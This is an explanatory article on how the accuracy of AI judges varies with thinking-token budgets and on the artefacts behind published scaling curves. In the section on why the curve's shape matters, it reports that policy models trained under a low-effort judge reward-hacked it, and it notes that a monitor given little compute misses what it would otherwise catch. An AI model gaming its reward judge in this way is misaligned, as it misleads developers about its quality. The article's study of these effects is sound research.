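# Measuring how the accuracy of AI judges changes with inference compute

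## What is a scaling curve for an AI judge?

An AI judge, which some papers call an "evaluator" or a "verifier", is a language model that assesses another model's output. Developers either prompt a general-purpose model to act as a judge or train one for the job. A judge can work through an item at length before it answers, and whoever runs it can partly control how much compute it uses. A scaling curve plots a measure of the judge's quality against the compute used per item. Some of the curves that researchers published in 2025 and 2026 rise steadily, some are flat and some fall.

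### Verdicts and reference labels

Metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which predate AI judges, grade text by counting the words it shares with a reference answer. This works badly for open-ended requests, where two good answers may have few words in common. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) surveys the use of language models to grade text and writes the task as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where the judge J takes one or more candidate outputs C and returns a verdict R.

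Verdicts come in several formats. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to explain in two sentences why the sky is blue. For a pairwise verdict, the judge reads two replies and names the better one, such as "A". For a pass/fail verdict, it reads one reply and a criterion, such as "mentions that air scatters blue light more than red", and returns "pass" or "fail". For a scored verdict, it reads one reply and returns a number, such as 7 on a scale from 0 to 9.

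To find out whether a verdict is right, the experimenter needs a reference label to score it against. Human raters can supply one. *PanCanBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about pancreatic cancer, used GPT-5 to grade answers against a rubric and had two oncology fellows independently grade answers to 40 of the questions (424 rubric criteria), so that the judge's agreement with each doctor could be compared with the doctors' agreement with each other. In mathematics and programming, a known solution or a set of tests can supply the label. Some experimenters use a stronger model instead. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) took the verdicts of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as the truth for a set of smaller judges.

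Any of these sources can be wrong. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports substantial inconsistency even in human "gold standard" judgments on complex tasks. A scaling curve therefore shows how often the judge agrees with the labels, which measures correctness only to the extent that the labels are correct.

### Thinking tokens, and two ways to spend more of them

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long deliberation before it answers. OpenAI's o1 popularized the idea, and DeepSeek-R1 followed about four months later with details of its training recipe, as Raschka recounts in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*. The deliberation is ordinary text, and the tokens (word pieces) in it are called thinking tokens. A special marker ends the deliberation, and the model then writes its answer. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning*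 (Xia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) lists rechecking a step, going back after an error and switching to another approach as habits that are common in such text and rarer in older step-by-step answers. A judge could, for example, redo a sum in the candidate answer or reread the user's instructions.

Providers usually offer this as an effort setting. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the values range from "none" to "max", depending on the model, and models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks. An effort setting therefore does not fix the number of tokens, and a judge set to "high" may write a few hundred tokens about one item and several thousand about the next.

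The two basic ways to give a judge more compute are sequential and parallel scaling. These standard names appear in *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a paper about solving problems rather than judging them. In sequential scaling, later computation depends on earlier computation, as in one long deliberation. In parallel scaling, the computations run independently and a rule combines their results. A judge with 4,000 thinking tokens could write one deliberation of that length, or write eight of 500 tokens each and take a majority vote.

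When a judge gives scores, averaging them can replace voting. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest version, in which the model scores the same candidate M times and the mean becomes the verdict. Ranking N candidates this way takes M × N calls. Averaging reduces the effect of random variation between scores, but more repetitions don't correct an error that the judge makes every time.

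### The curve as a function of a budget

Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, give a general definition of a scaling curve that carries over to judges. It starts from a family of procedures, one for each budget B. Every operation in a procedure has a cost in a declared unit, whether the operation generates a token, calls a checker or combines several results, and the costs together may not exceed B. For a judge, the curve is then

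G(B) = E[ U(v, r) ]

Here v is the judge's verdict on an item when the procedure may use up to B, and r is the item's reference label. An item consists of the user's request and one or more candidate outputs. The function U measures the quality of the verdict. In the simplest case, U is 1 when v matches r and 0 otherwise, so G(B) is the judge's accuracy. E is the average over the distribution of items and over the randomness in the judge's text, since a judge that samples its words can reach different verdicts on the same item at the same budget.

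Experimenters estimate G by running the judge on a benchmark at a few budgets, averaging the results at each, and connecting the points. Muennighoff and colleagues treat the resulting curve as a function of thinking tokens and summarize it with three numbers: the average slope over all pairs of points, the highest value, and the share of runs that stayed within the intended token limits.

Hariri and colleagues use "scaling" for any relation between performance and budget. They say explicitly that the term does not imply a curve that always rises, so a flat or falling curve also counts as a scaling curve.

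The definition requires the judge to stay the same from one budget to the next, and some of the most quotable results don't meet this requirement. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on deliberations that gpt-oss-120b had written at low, medium and high effort. The resulting judges used an average of 43, 200 and 982 thinking tokens, and their agreement with gpt-oss-120b was 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3 (Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement, times 100). These points don't form a scaling curve because each belongs to a separately trained judge. The low-effort judge also had fewer training examples, about 125,000 compared with about 165,000 for each of the other two. The results are good evidence that judges trained to think longer agreed more with gpt-oss-120b, but they don't show how any one judge would perform with a larger budget.

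A judge's scaling curve also depends on the conditions under which it was measured. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the quantity it measures as depending on the model, the protocol, the task distribution, the information visible to the model, the environment, the surrounding software and the budget. It presents each measured success rate as an estimate for that configuration rather than an intrinsic property of the model. The experiments concern models that solve tasks, with judging as one of the steps, but the same point applies to a judge on its own. A claim that a judge improves with more thinking is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the other conditions.

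### Why people want to know its shape

Judges supply the reward when developers train a model on tasks that no program can check, such as creative writing. Liu and colleagues used their judges this way. Models trained under the low-effort judge were more prone to reward hacking, scoring high with that judge but low with gpt-oss-120b. Models trained under the medium-effort judge scored higher with gpt-oss-120b, and those trained under the high-effort judge scored higher still on average. Gpt-oss-120b is itself an AI judge, so its scores reflect its own errors, but they suggest that a judge's thinking time can affect the model it trains. That thinking also takes a lot of compute. The team set aside four eight-GPU machines for its reasoning judges, as many as it used for the training itself.

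Judges also produce benchmark scores. In *PanCanBench*, a model's final score is the points awarded by rubric grading, minus penalties, as a percentage of the maximum, so a mistake by GPT-5 directly affects the score of the model it grades. Judges are also used for oversight. Li and colleagues describe using them to assess whether outputs are safe and to detect malicious prompts, and *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) names monitoring as one use of models that turn outputs into scores. An operator who has a judge read everything a deployed system does must choose how much compute to use for each verdict. Extra thinking wastes money if the scaling curve is flat, but if the curve is steep, a monitor that uses little compute will miss things it would have caught with more.

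The evidence does not settle the choice in general. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared small Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, on three benchmarks of pairwise verdicts. Reasoning raised accuracy most on mathematics and code. On safety and knowledge it helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), judges were right 96.5 percent of the time at their default effort and 96.4 percent at low effort. Each comparison covers only two settings, so it can show a difference in accuracy but not the shape of the curve between or beyond them.

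Even a sound comparison of two judges at one token budget may not hold at another. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) reports that rankings of language models in general change with the number of tokens each model may generate. If two judges' accuracy curves also cross, the judge that is more accurate at 500 tokens can be less accurate at 5,000.

### Five choices that shape a curve

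Much of the disagreement may come from how experimenters build their curves. Five choices matter most:

1. Control of thinking: the experimenter can pick an effort setting, impose a thinking cap, or use budget forcing (cutting a deliberation short or prolonging it by intervening in the text), and the same judge may reason differently under each.
2. Unit of compute: the horizontal axis can show thinking tokens, all tokens, number of verdicts, arithmetic operations, seconds or dollars.
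3. Quality measure: the vertical axis can show pairwise accuracy, agreement corrected for chance, the success of the answers a judge selects, or something narrower, and these need not move together.
4. Benchmark: items that are too easy or uniformly too hard leave a curve little room to rise, and errors in the labels limit how high it can go.
5. Judge model: judges differ in size, in training and in how well they do without any thinking at all, so the same extra tokens can help one and do nothing for another.

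*OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which tests judges of agents that operate a computer, shows that the choice of quality measure can reverse the conclusion about whether a judge improves with more reasoning effort. Judges generally improved on most measures as effort rose, but two of the models generally got worse at telling whether a subgoal was feasible.

### One judge on several axes

The choice of axis can change how a scaling curve looks even when the measurements stay the same. Suppose a judge compares pairs of long reports, and each pair with its instructions is 6,000 input tokens. The judge always uses all the thinking tokens it is allowed, and its verdict adds a negligible number more. The provider charges $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens.

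| Thinking tokens per verdict | Pairwise accuracy | All tokens per verdict | Cost of 1,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 70% | 6,250 | $7.25 |
| 500 | 73% | 6,500 | $8.50 |
| 1,000 | 76% | 7,000 | $11.00 |
| 2,000 | 79% | 8,000 | $16.00 |
| 4,000 | 82% | 10,000 | $26.00 |

Each doubling of thinking tokens adds 3 points of accuracy, which can look like steady progress or a plateau depending on the horizontal axis. On a logarithmic axis, where each doubling takes up the same width, the curve is a straight line. On a linear axis, it rises steeply and then flattens, because accuracy increases by 12 points per thousand tokens between 250 and 500 tokens, but by only 1.5 points per thousand between 2,000 and 4,000.

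How much more compute an improvement takes depends on the unit. Raising accuracy from 70 to 82 percent takes 16 times as many thinking tokens, but it costs only 3.6 times as much money and takes 1.6 times as many total tokens, because the judge has to read both reports no matter how much it thinks. If the items were short instead of long reports, the three ratios would be much closer.

The measured slope also depends on the range of budgets tested. For the same judge on the same items, the average slope, computed as Muennighoff and colleagues do, is 8.7 points per thousand tokens across the three smallest budgets and 2.2 across the three largest. The vertical axis can also exaggerate or hide the gain. A 12-point gain fills three quarters of the height of a chart that runs from 68 to 84 percent, but only about an eighth of one that runs from 0 to 100.

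## How is a judge made to think for longer or shorter?

The judge in the example above always used its whole allowance of thinking tokens. Real reasoning models usually stop on their own before they reach the limit, sooner on some items than on others. To plot a scaling curve, an experimenter has to change when the model stops, and each common way of doing this also changes something else.

Thinking caps and budget forcing interfere with the text while the model is writing it. Requested budgets, effort settings and on/off switches change the model's instructions or mode, and the model then stops on its own. An experimenter can also split one judgment into several smaller ones.

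### Thinking caps

Under a thinking cap, the software that runs the judge counts its thinking tokens. If the count reaches the cap before the judge has stopped thinking, the software inserts the end-of-thinking marker, and the judge has to give a verdict based on what it has written so far. The cap sets only a maximum, so a judge with a cap of 8,000 tokens may still use 600 on most items.

Some experimenters limit the whole output instead of only the thinking. A judge that reaches this limit returns no verdict. *SLMJury* (2026), a comparison of small and large models as judges, used limits of 10 and 8,192 tokens. With the 10-token limit, models that always think used all 10 on reasoning and returned no verdict.

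*Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) measured the effect of token limits on models answering questions. With a total limit of 512 tokens, Qwen3-14B reached the limit before finishing on every call in one of three tasks. In a second condition, the software ended thinking at 512 tokens and allowed up to 1,500 more for the answer. Qwen3-14B's share of readable answers rose by 53 to 78 percentage points, depending on the task. The second condition both forced thinking to end and allowed more tokens, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. It does show that an accuracy curve can climb steeply at low token limits just because more outputs contain an answer.

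In *Reward Reasoning Model*, Guo, Chi and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem with one of the clearest thinking-cap experiments on judges. They trained judges of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, starting from Qwen models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on the output of its R1 model. Each judge picks the better of two responses, with no ties allowed. In training, a judge earned +1 for choosing correctly and −1 otherwise, and it could write up to 8,192 tokens per item. The team then tested the judges on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning, under a series of rising limits on thinking length, and cut off any deliberation that reached its limit.

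A model can go on reasoning in its answer after the software has ended its thinking, which defeats the purpose of the cap. *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model that, when prompted for its final answer, sometimes kept correcting itself until it ran out of tokens in the middle of a sentence. To prevent this, Guo and colleagues measured how much the 32-billion-parameter judge wrote on RewardBench after its thinking had ended. It always needed fewer than 100 tokens, so they allowed 100 tokens for the answer in every run.

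Accuracy rose with the limit for all three judges, and Guo and colleagues conclude that the judges make effective use of longer thinking. Because the allowance for the answer was small and constant, hidden reasoning in the answer can't explain the rise. The allowance may be too small at low limits, since a judge that the software interrupts mid-argument might need more than 100 tokens to finish. The interruption's effect on the deliberation itself is a larger problem.

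### Recovery from interruption

A cap doesn't affect anything that the judge writes before reaching it. If a deliberation ends by itself after 700 tokens, raising the cap from 1,000 to 2,000 can't change the verdict, apart from random variation between runs. The whole gain from a higher cap must therefore come from items on which the lower cap interrupted the judge. Let F(c) be the share of deliberations that finish within a cap of c tokens. The judge's accuracy is then

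G(c) = F(c) · A_done(c) + (1 − F(c)) · A_cut(c)

where A_done is its accuracy on items where it finished and A_cut its accuracy on items where the cap interrupted it.

Suppose a judge is right 85 percent of the time when it finishes deliberating and 60 percent of the time when the token cap cuts it off, whatever the cap. If half of its deliberations finish within 1,000 tokens and 95 percent finish within 4,000, raising the cap from 1,000 to 4,000 raises its measured accuracy from 72.5 to about 84 percent. Part of that gain comes from cutting off fewer deliberations, so the full 11 points can't be credited to 3,000 extra tokens of thinking. A judge that had learned to reach its verdict within 1,000 tokens might have scored well above 72.5 percent at the lower cap.

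The formula also explains why capped curves level off. F(c) is close to 1 once the cap exceeds the length of nearly every deliberation, so raising the cap further has little effect. Because the plateau only reflects where the judge's deliberations end, we can't use it to tell whether the judge would do better if it thought for longer.

This artefact could affect the judges of Guo and colleagues. Their reward depended only on the verdict, so it didn't encourage them to finish in much less than 8,192 tokens. A low cap can stop such a judge after it has examined the first response but before it examines the second.

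A judge that never deliberates provides a useful baseline, and the same team trained one, called DirectJudge, on the same data and base models. On RewardBench, with thinking left to run its course, the advantage of the reasoning judges over DirectJudge was small overall and large on reasoning items:

| Size of judge | DirectJudge, overall | Reasoning judge, overall | DirectJudge, reasoning items | Reasoning judge, reasoning items |
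|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 80.2 | 82.2 | 79.5 | 90.0 |
| 32 billion | 90.4 | 91.2 | 90.9 | 98.3 |

A judge trained to answer without thinking can do so and lose only 0.8 to 2 points overall. If a capped curve starts further below its final level than that, the extra gap probably comes from cutting off the judge's thinking.

The *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) gives an example of a model scoring lower with a tight limit on its thinking than with no thinking at all. Skywork-R1V3 answers questions about images. On the MMMU benchmark, it scored 68.9 percent with thinking off and 61.6 percent with thinking on and a limit of 1,024 tokens. Its score then rose to 67.7 percent at 2,000 tokens, 72.3 at 4,000, 75.2 at 8,000 and 76.0 at 16,000. The report describes this 14.4-point rise as a scaling law, but the first 7.3 points only brought the model back to its score without thinking.

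Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, found the same thing in Google's Gemini 2.5 models, though they tested the models on answering factual questions from memory, not on judging. When they raised the thinking budget from 256 to 1,024 tokens, the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the SimpleQA benchmark improved by more than 6 percent. Raising it further to 2,048 tokens brought no more improvement. Zhao and colleagues attribute the initial gains to the models having enough tokens to finish reasoning, which they could not do on smaller budgets.

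One of their examples asks who would have been prime minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier. With 256 tokens, the summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro's thinking ended at the new birth year, 1958, and the model answered Harold Macmillan. With 512 tokens, the summary reached 1968, the year she would have turned ten, and the model correctly answered Harold Wilson.

Interruption can also lead a model to decline to answer. On a low budget, Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained from 41.2 percent of the questions in FRAMES, a benchmark of multi-step questions. A judge that must name one of two responses has to guess instead of abstaining. A guess is right about half the time, so interruption should lower pairwise accuracy less than it lowers the accuracy of open-ended answers.

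Some of the accuracy lost when reasoning is cut short may come from the way the answer is extracted. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) interrupted seven reasoning models on five multiple-choice benchmarks and forced them to answer. After 500 tokens, their answers were right 65.5 percent of the time on average. A separate model called Jev, which picks an option without writing any reasoning, was right 68.0 percent of the time from the question alone. When Jev read the other models' reasoning, capped at 1,500 tokens, it beat their own forced answers by 4.1 percentage points overall and by 8.6 points on the questions where the cap had interrupted them. Because Jev also uses its own knowledge, these figures don't show how much useful material the unfinished reasoning contained, but they do suggest that an interrupted model makes poor use of the reasoning it has already written.

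### Training a judge for each budget

One way to reduce the artefact is to train the judge to work within the limit. *RM-R1* (2025) did this with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's output, using the same limit in training as in testing. The limits were 512, 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. Average performance on three benchmarks still trended clearly upward as the limit increased. This is better evidence for the value of long deliberations than testing one judge under different limits, because each version had a chance to learn to finish in time.

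However, the five points come from five separately trained judges, so, like the points from Liu and colleagues, they don't form a scaling curve. They show how good a judge can become when its developer trains it for a given budget.

*StartLux-Decision* (2026) used a gentler version of the same approach on models that choose between options, a task close to judging. During training, it penalized deliberations that ran past a chosen length. A threshold of 512 tokens roughly halved the length of the reasoning and lowered accuracy on paired items to 52.9 percent, from 61.7 percent without the penalty. So longer deliberation improved accuracy, even when the model had been able to adapt to shorter deliberation. Without the penalty, though, about a third of the deliberations failed to end within the 4,096-token limit, compared with about a tenth at a threshold of 3,072 tokens.

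A budget can also raise accuracy on some items and lower it on others. In a 4-billion-parameter version of the model, a threshold of 2,048 tokens raised accuracy by 2.5 points on items that had taken fewer than 512 tokens before this training, but lowered it by 5.9 points on items that had taken between 2,048 and 4,095. Whether that budget appears to improve accuracy overall therefore depends on a benchmark's mix of easy and hard items.

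### Budget forcing

Budget forcing shortens a model's thinking in the same way as a thinking cap. To lengthen it, the software replaces the end-of-thinking marker with a word such as "Wait" when the model generates it, and the model continues from there. Muennighoff and colleagues popularized the method in *s1*, where a few such extensions improved accuracy on difficult problems.

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, tested the effect of going further. They used three sets of mathematics problems and three small models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's output, with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters. In the main version, they varied how many times they added "Wait" without fixing the length of the deliberation. In the second, they kept adding the word until the deliberation reached an exact number of tokens, from 256 to 16,384, and then ended it.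 In the third, they enforced a minimum number of tokens.

On GSM-8K, a set of grade-school problems, the smallest model used an average of 385 thinking tokens when its thinking length was not controlled, and got 82.2 percent right. Extending its thinking to 1,100 tokens raised accuracy to 87.3 percent, but at 15,980 tokens accuracy fell to 70.3 percent. Accuracy rose and then fell for all three models on all three problem sets. In the exact-length version, accuracy mostly declined as the target increased.

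The transcripts show how a model can switch from a correct answer to a wrong one when it thinks for longer. In one problem, someone buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raise its value by 150 percent. The model correctly calculated the profit as $70,000, and it gave the same answer after 5,000 tokens of extended thinking. After 12,000 tokens, it answered that the buyer lost $10,000.

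Ghosal and colleagues used two methods to produce each of these curves. They capped the model's thinking to get the points to the left of its natural length, and added "Wait" to get the points to the right. The truncation artefact could therefore affect the left side of each curve, and the added word could itself affect the right side.

Forced thinking differs from unprompted thinking in at least two ways. First, a model that stops by itself tends to write more about some problems than others, whereas forcing adds text to every item, including those where the model already had the answer. Second, "Wait" usually introduces a doubt or a correction in the deliberations of reasoning models, so adding it after a correct conclusion pushes the model to look for an error that isn't there.

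*The Markovian Thinker* (2025) supports this account. It forced the same 1.5-billion-parameter model to continue thinking up to 20 times on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Accuracy fell steadily as average thinking rose from about 17,000 to 25,000 tokens. The paper found that the added text often overwrote useful partial work. Budget forcing did worse than letting the model think normally in almost all of the paper's comparisons, which covered several models and benchmarks.

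### Can randomness explain the rise and fall?

Ghosal and colleagues propose a different explanation for the whole pattern, including the initial gain. They sampled several answers after each added "Wait" and measured how widely the answers varied. On GSM-8K, the entropy (spread) of the smallest model's answers rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as thinking grew from 385 to 6,136 tokens. They argue that forcing mostly makes answers more random, and that a little randomness can raise accuracy without improving the reasoning.

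A simple model illustrates the argument. Suppose answers follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The reward for an answer is a bell curve of the same form, centered on the best answer m, with variance s². The expected reward is

E[reward] = 1/√(2π(σ² + s²)) · exp( −(m − μ)² / (2(σ² + s²)) )

Setting the derivative with respect to σ² to zero puts the maximum at σ² + s² = (m − μ)². If the typical answer is far from the best one, more spread helps up to this maximum, because some answers land near m by luck, and hurts beyond it. If the typical answer is already close to the best one, any added spread hurts.

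The argument is weaker for a judge that picks one of two responses. Suppose forcing turns a share λ of its verdicts into coin flips, equally often on all pairs. Its accuracy then changes from a to (1 − λ)a + λ/2, which is lower whenever a is above one half. A judge with 80 percent accuracy would fall to 74 percent if a fifth of its verdicts became random. Randomness could raise such a judge's accuracy only if it mainly affected pairs the judge would otherwise get wrong. An initial rise in a pairwise judge's forced curve would therefore be harder to attribute to luck than the one on GSM-8K.

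Later work suggests that the decline isn't inevitable when models use more tokens either. In *Thinking Long, but Short*, Metel, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested two of the same R1-derived models on five sets of questions, allowing up to 2, 4, 6, 10, 20, 50 or 100 extra rounds of thinking, or an unlimited number. With ordinary budget forcing, accuracy peaked at two extra rounds, at 1.069 times the unforced level for the smaller model and 1.090 times for the larger one, and then became unstable.

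Metel and colleagues also tried a variant called Min-Seek. It adds "Wait" in the same way, but between rounds the model keeps in its working memory only the prompt, its original deliberation and the shortest extra round so far. The smaller model's accuracy then settled at 1.137 times the unforced level from 100 rounds onward. Both methods used the same number of rounds, so much of the decline under ordinary forcing must come from the accumulated text the model has to read.

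Few experiments have applied forced extension to judges. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) does so with ThinkPRM, a judge that checks the steps of a solution. After a first check, the software adds a phrase such as "Let's verify again". This phrase doesn't imply that the first check was wrong, so it may lead to fewer needless reversals than "Wait". An accuracy curve measured with one phrase may not hold for budget forcing in general.

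### Requested budgets

An experimenter can also request an amount of thinking in the prompt, for example "use about 2,000 tokens". This avoids interrupting the model, but doesn't guarantee that it will think for the requested length. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), R1 doesn't reliably keep to a budget in its prompt. Its training rewarded correct answers in the right format, but not keeping to a requested length. The same team trained a small model with a reward that penalized departures from the budget. That model kept closer to the budget, but was less accurate than one trained with the original reward.

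Several providers offer a token budget as a parameter. Zhao and colleagues describe the one for Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 as guidance on how much to think, but in practice small budgets interrupted Gemini 2.5. For Claude Sonnet 4, the team also stated the budget in the prompt and told the model to use all of it. The average length of its thinking nearly tripled over the range of budgets, but its accuracy on factual questions rose by less than 2 percent.

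Telling a judge to use every token in its budget changes its instructions from one point on the curve to the next. This might make the judge look harder for faults, which would alter its standards as well as its thinking time. The horizontal axis also needs to show the tokens the judge used, which can differ from its budget. With a budget of 256 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash used an average of 192 on SimpleQA.

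### Effort settings

With an effort setting, the experimenter picks a level such as "low" or "high", and the provider has already decided how the model should behave at that level. The judge ends its reasoning on its own at each setting, so truncation is much less likely than under a cap. Most users of commercial models have this same control, so the results apply directly to their choice of setting.

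The drawback is that the setting only loosely determines the number of tokens. When Zhao and colleagues raised o4-mini's effort, it wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens, but its accuracy barely changed. On FRAMES, GPT-5 gained 3 to 5 percent between low and medium effort and nothing more at high effort, although its average thinking more than doubled again. Without the token counts, a reader couldn't tell whether more thinking had stopped helping or the setting had barely changed the model's behavior.

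That ambiguity affects a result in *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The judges in the study read a record of an agent's actions in a text-based environment, such as a simulated household or online shop, and estimate on a scale from 0 to 1 how close the agent is to its goal. The error measure is √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the estimates and the agent's true progress, so lower is better. Gpt-oss-20b had an error of 0.324 at low effort and 0.322 at medium effort. An operator choosing between the two settings can conclude that medium effort made almost no difference on this task. The result is weaker evidence about the effect of thinking time, because the setting names don't show how much longer the judge thought at medium effort.

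Effort settings also give only a few points on a curve, at intervals the provider chose. The names don't mean the same thing across models, so two judges set to "medium" don't necessarily use similar amounts of compute.

### Switching thinking on and off

Hybrid models can answer with or without thinking first, so the two modes can be compared using the same weights. For each model, Zhang and colleagues report the difference in accuracy between the modes and the ratio of the tokens they use. This is a clean test of whether a particular judge benefits from thinking at all.

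Changing the token limit can change more than the length of a judge's reasoning. In *SLMJury*, judges with a 10-token limit had to reply with a single word and were told to look only at the final answer. The software always chose the most likely next token. With 8,192 tokens, the judges reasoned step by step before giving a verdict, and for models with a thinking mode, the software sampled tokens with some randomness. A difference in results between the two conditions could come from the deliberation, the instructions or the sampling.

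Shen and colleagues also ran Qwen3-14B with and without thinking. Thinking reduced its error from 0.424 to 0.349, which corresponds to a rise in correlation from roughly 0.64 to 0.76. The error fell more in a simulated science laboratory (from 0.542 to 0.371) than in household tasks (from 0.395 to 0.370).

This result and the flat result for gpt-oss-20b come from different models, so they can't establish for either one that some thinking helps and more thinking doesn't. Zhao and colleagues tested a single model at several effort settings, again on factual questions. GPT-5 got 14.6 percent of FRAMES questions right at its "minimal" setting, where it wrote practically no reasoning, and 64.9 percent at low effort. Higher settings added little by comparison. Much of the first jump reflects a greater willingness to answer, because GPT-5 abstained from 75 percent of the questions at the minimal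 setting. An on/off comparison of GPT-5 would have shown a huge benefit from thinking, but not that the gains level off after low effort.

### Splitting the judgment into steps

An experimenter can also increase compute by having the judge assess a solution one step or criterion at a time, then combining the verdicts with a rule. The experimenter sets the number of steps or criteria, and total thinking grows with that number.

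Splitting a solution into steps and judging each one changes the task as well as the amount of thinking. Checking whether a step follows from the previous one is different from checking whether the final answer is right, since a solution can contain a flawed step and still reach the correct result. The rule for combining the verdicts also matters. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 3 percent of sound steps, its errors are independent, and one rejected step is enough to fail a solution. A correct solution with ten steps then passes only 74 percent of the time (0.97¹⁰). Dividing solutions into more steps would make this judge stricter, and its accuracy could fall even if each verdict stayed as reliable as before.

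### The methods compared

| Method | What the experimenter holds fixed | Main artefact |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking cap | The longest possible deliberation | Low caps interrupt the judge, so part of the rise is recovery from interruption |
| Separate training for each budget | The same limit in training and testing | Each point belongs to a different judge |
| Budget forcing to prolong thinking | The number of extensions, or an exact or minimum length | The added word can push the judge to abandon a correct verdict, and accumulated text can make it unstable |
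| Requested token budget | The number in the prompt or parameter | The judge may not follow the request, and its instructions change from point to point |
| Effort setting | The provider's named level | The number of tokens is uncontrolled, and the points are few and unevenly spaced |
| Thinking on or off | The model's weights | Prompt and sampling may change too, and two points can't show a curve's shape |
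| Separately judged steps | The number of parts and the rule for combining them | The task changes, and the combining rule can make the judge stricter or more lenient |

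## If long deliberations go with wrong verdicts, is length the cause?

All of the methods above change how long a judge thinks. An experimenter can also leave the length uncontrolled, record how many thinking tokens the judge uses for each verdict, and check whether the longer deliberations were right more often. Longer deliberations are usually wrong more often, but this doesn't show that the extra thinking caused the errors, because models also think longer about hard items, which they are more likely to get wrong anyway.

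### How pooled data can mislead

Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of easy and hard items. On each item, the judge deliberates either briefly or for twice as long, with equal probability:

| Items | Brief deliberation | Long deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 93% correct at 400 tokens | 96% correct at 800 tokens |
| Hard | 58% correct at 3,000 tokens | 65% correct at 6,000 tokens |

Longer thinking helps on both kinds of item. A judge that always deliberated at length would be right 80.5 percent of the time, compared with 75.5 percent for one that was always brief.

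Suppose the experimenter pools all the verdicts and sorts them by length. The shorter half are all on easy items, and 94.5 percent of them are correct. The longer half are all on hard items, and only 61.5 percent are correct, so accuracy appears to fall by 33 points as thinking gets longer. Comparing right and wrong verdicts is just as misleading, since the wrong ones average about 3,900 tokens and the right ones about 2,200. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox.

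Deliberation length varies enough between real items for this to matter. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, sorted competition mathematics problems by how often each model solved them. A 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's output used an average of 5,300 thinking tokens on the easiest third and 15,700 on the hardest. Subject matter can have the same effect. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, warn that some domains, such as algebra, may require longer reasoning and also have lower accuracy.

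*Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025), a study of legal reasoning, reports that models often spent more tokens on answers they got wrong, and treats its results as a challenge to the idea that more reasoning effort improves outcomes. It also reports that Qwen3-thinking averaged 9,596 tokens on one task and got 78.7 percent right, while GPT-5 averaged 3,189 and got 92.1 percent right. Neither finding shows how one model's accuracy on a given question would change if it thought for longer. The first pattern would appear if harder questions took longer, and the second compares two different models.

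### Ranking deliberations on the same item

One way to control for difficulty is to run the model on the same item many times. Its deliberations will vary in length because it samples its words at random, and the experimenter can check whether the longer ones end in wrong verdicts more often than the shorter ones.

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* tested R1 fifty times on each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024. The study rescaled the lengths so that each problem's shortest deliberation counted as 0 and its longest as 1, sorted the deliberations into five bins by length, and averaged each bin's accuracy across problems. Accuracy rose with length and then fell. R1 showed the same pattern when multiplying numbers of 7 to 11 digits. However long it thought, it was always right with numbers of up to six digits and almost always wrong with numbers of more than 12.

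*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) also found that length mattered mainly on questions the model could solve some of the time. This is partly inevitable, since accuracy has little room to change on very easy or very hard questions. On the questions the model sometimes solved, accuracy peaked at or slightly below the average length of a correct answer.

The difference in accuracy is larger between the shortest and longest answers. Hassid and colleagues generated 20 answers per question with each of four models and compared the shortest, the longest and a random one. For Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B, on three sets of competition mathematics, the shortest answers were right 63.4 percent of the time, random ones 47.7 percent and the longest 28.9 percent. For R1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the shortest answers did about as well as random ones (75.8 and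 76.2 percent), but the longest did much worse (63.1 percent).

These comparisons hold the question fixed, so its difficulty can't explain the results, but they don't control for how well each attempt was going. A model that makes an early mistake may write more as it works through the consequences, and may then get the answer wrong because of the mistake rather than the extra length.

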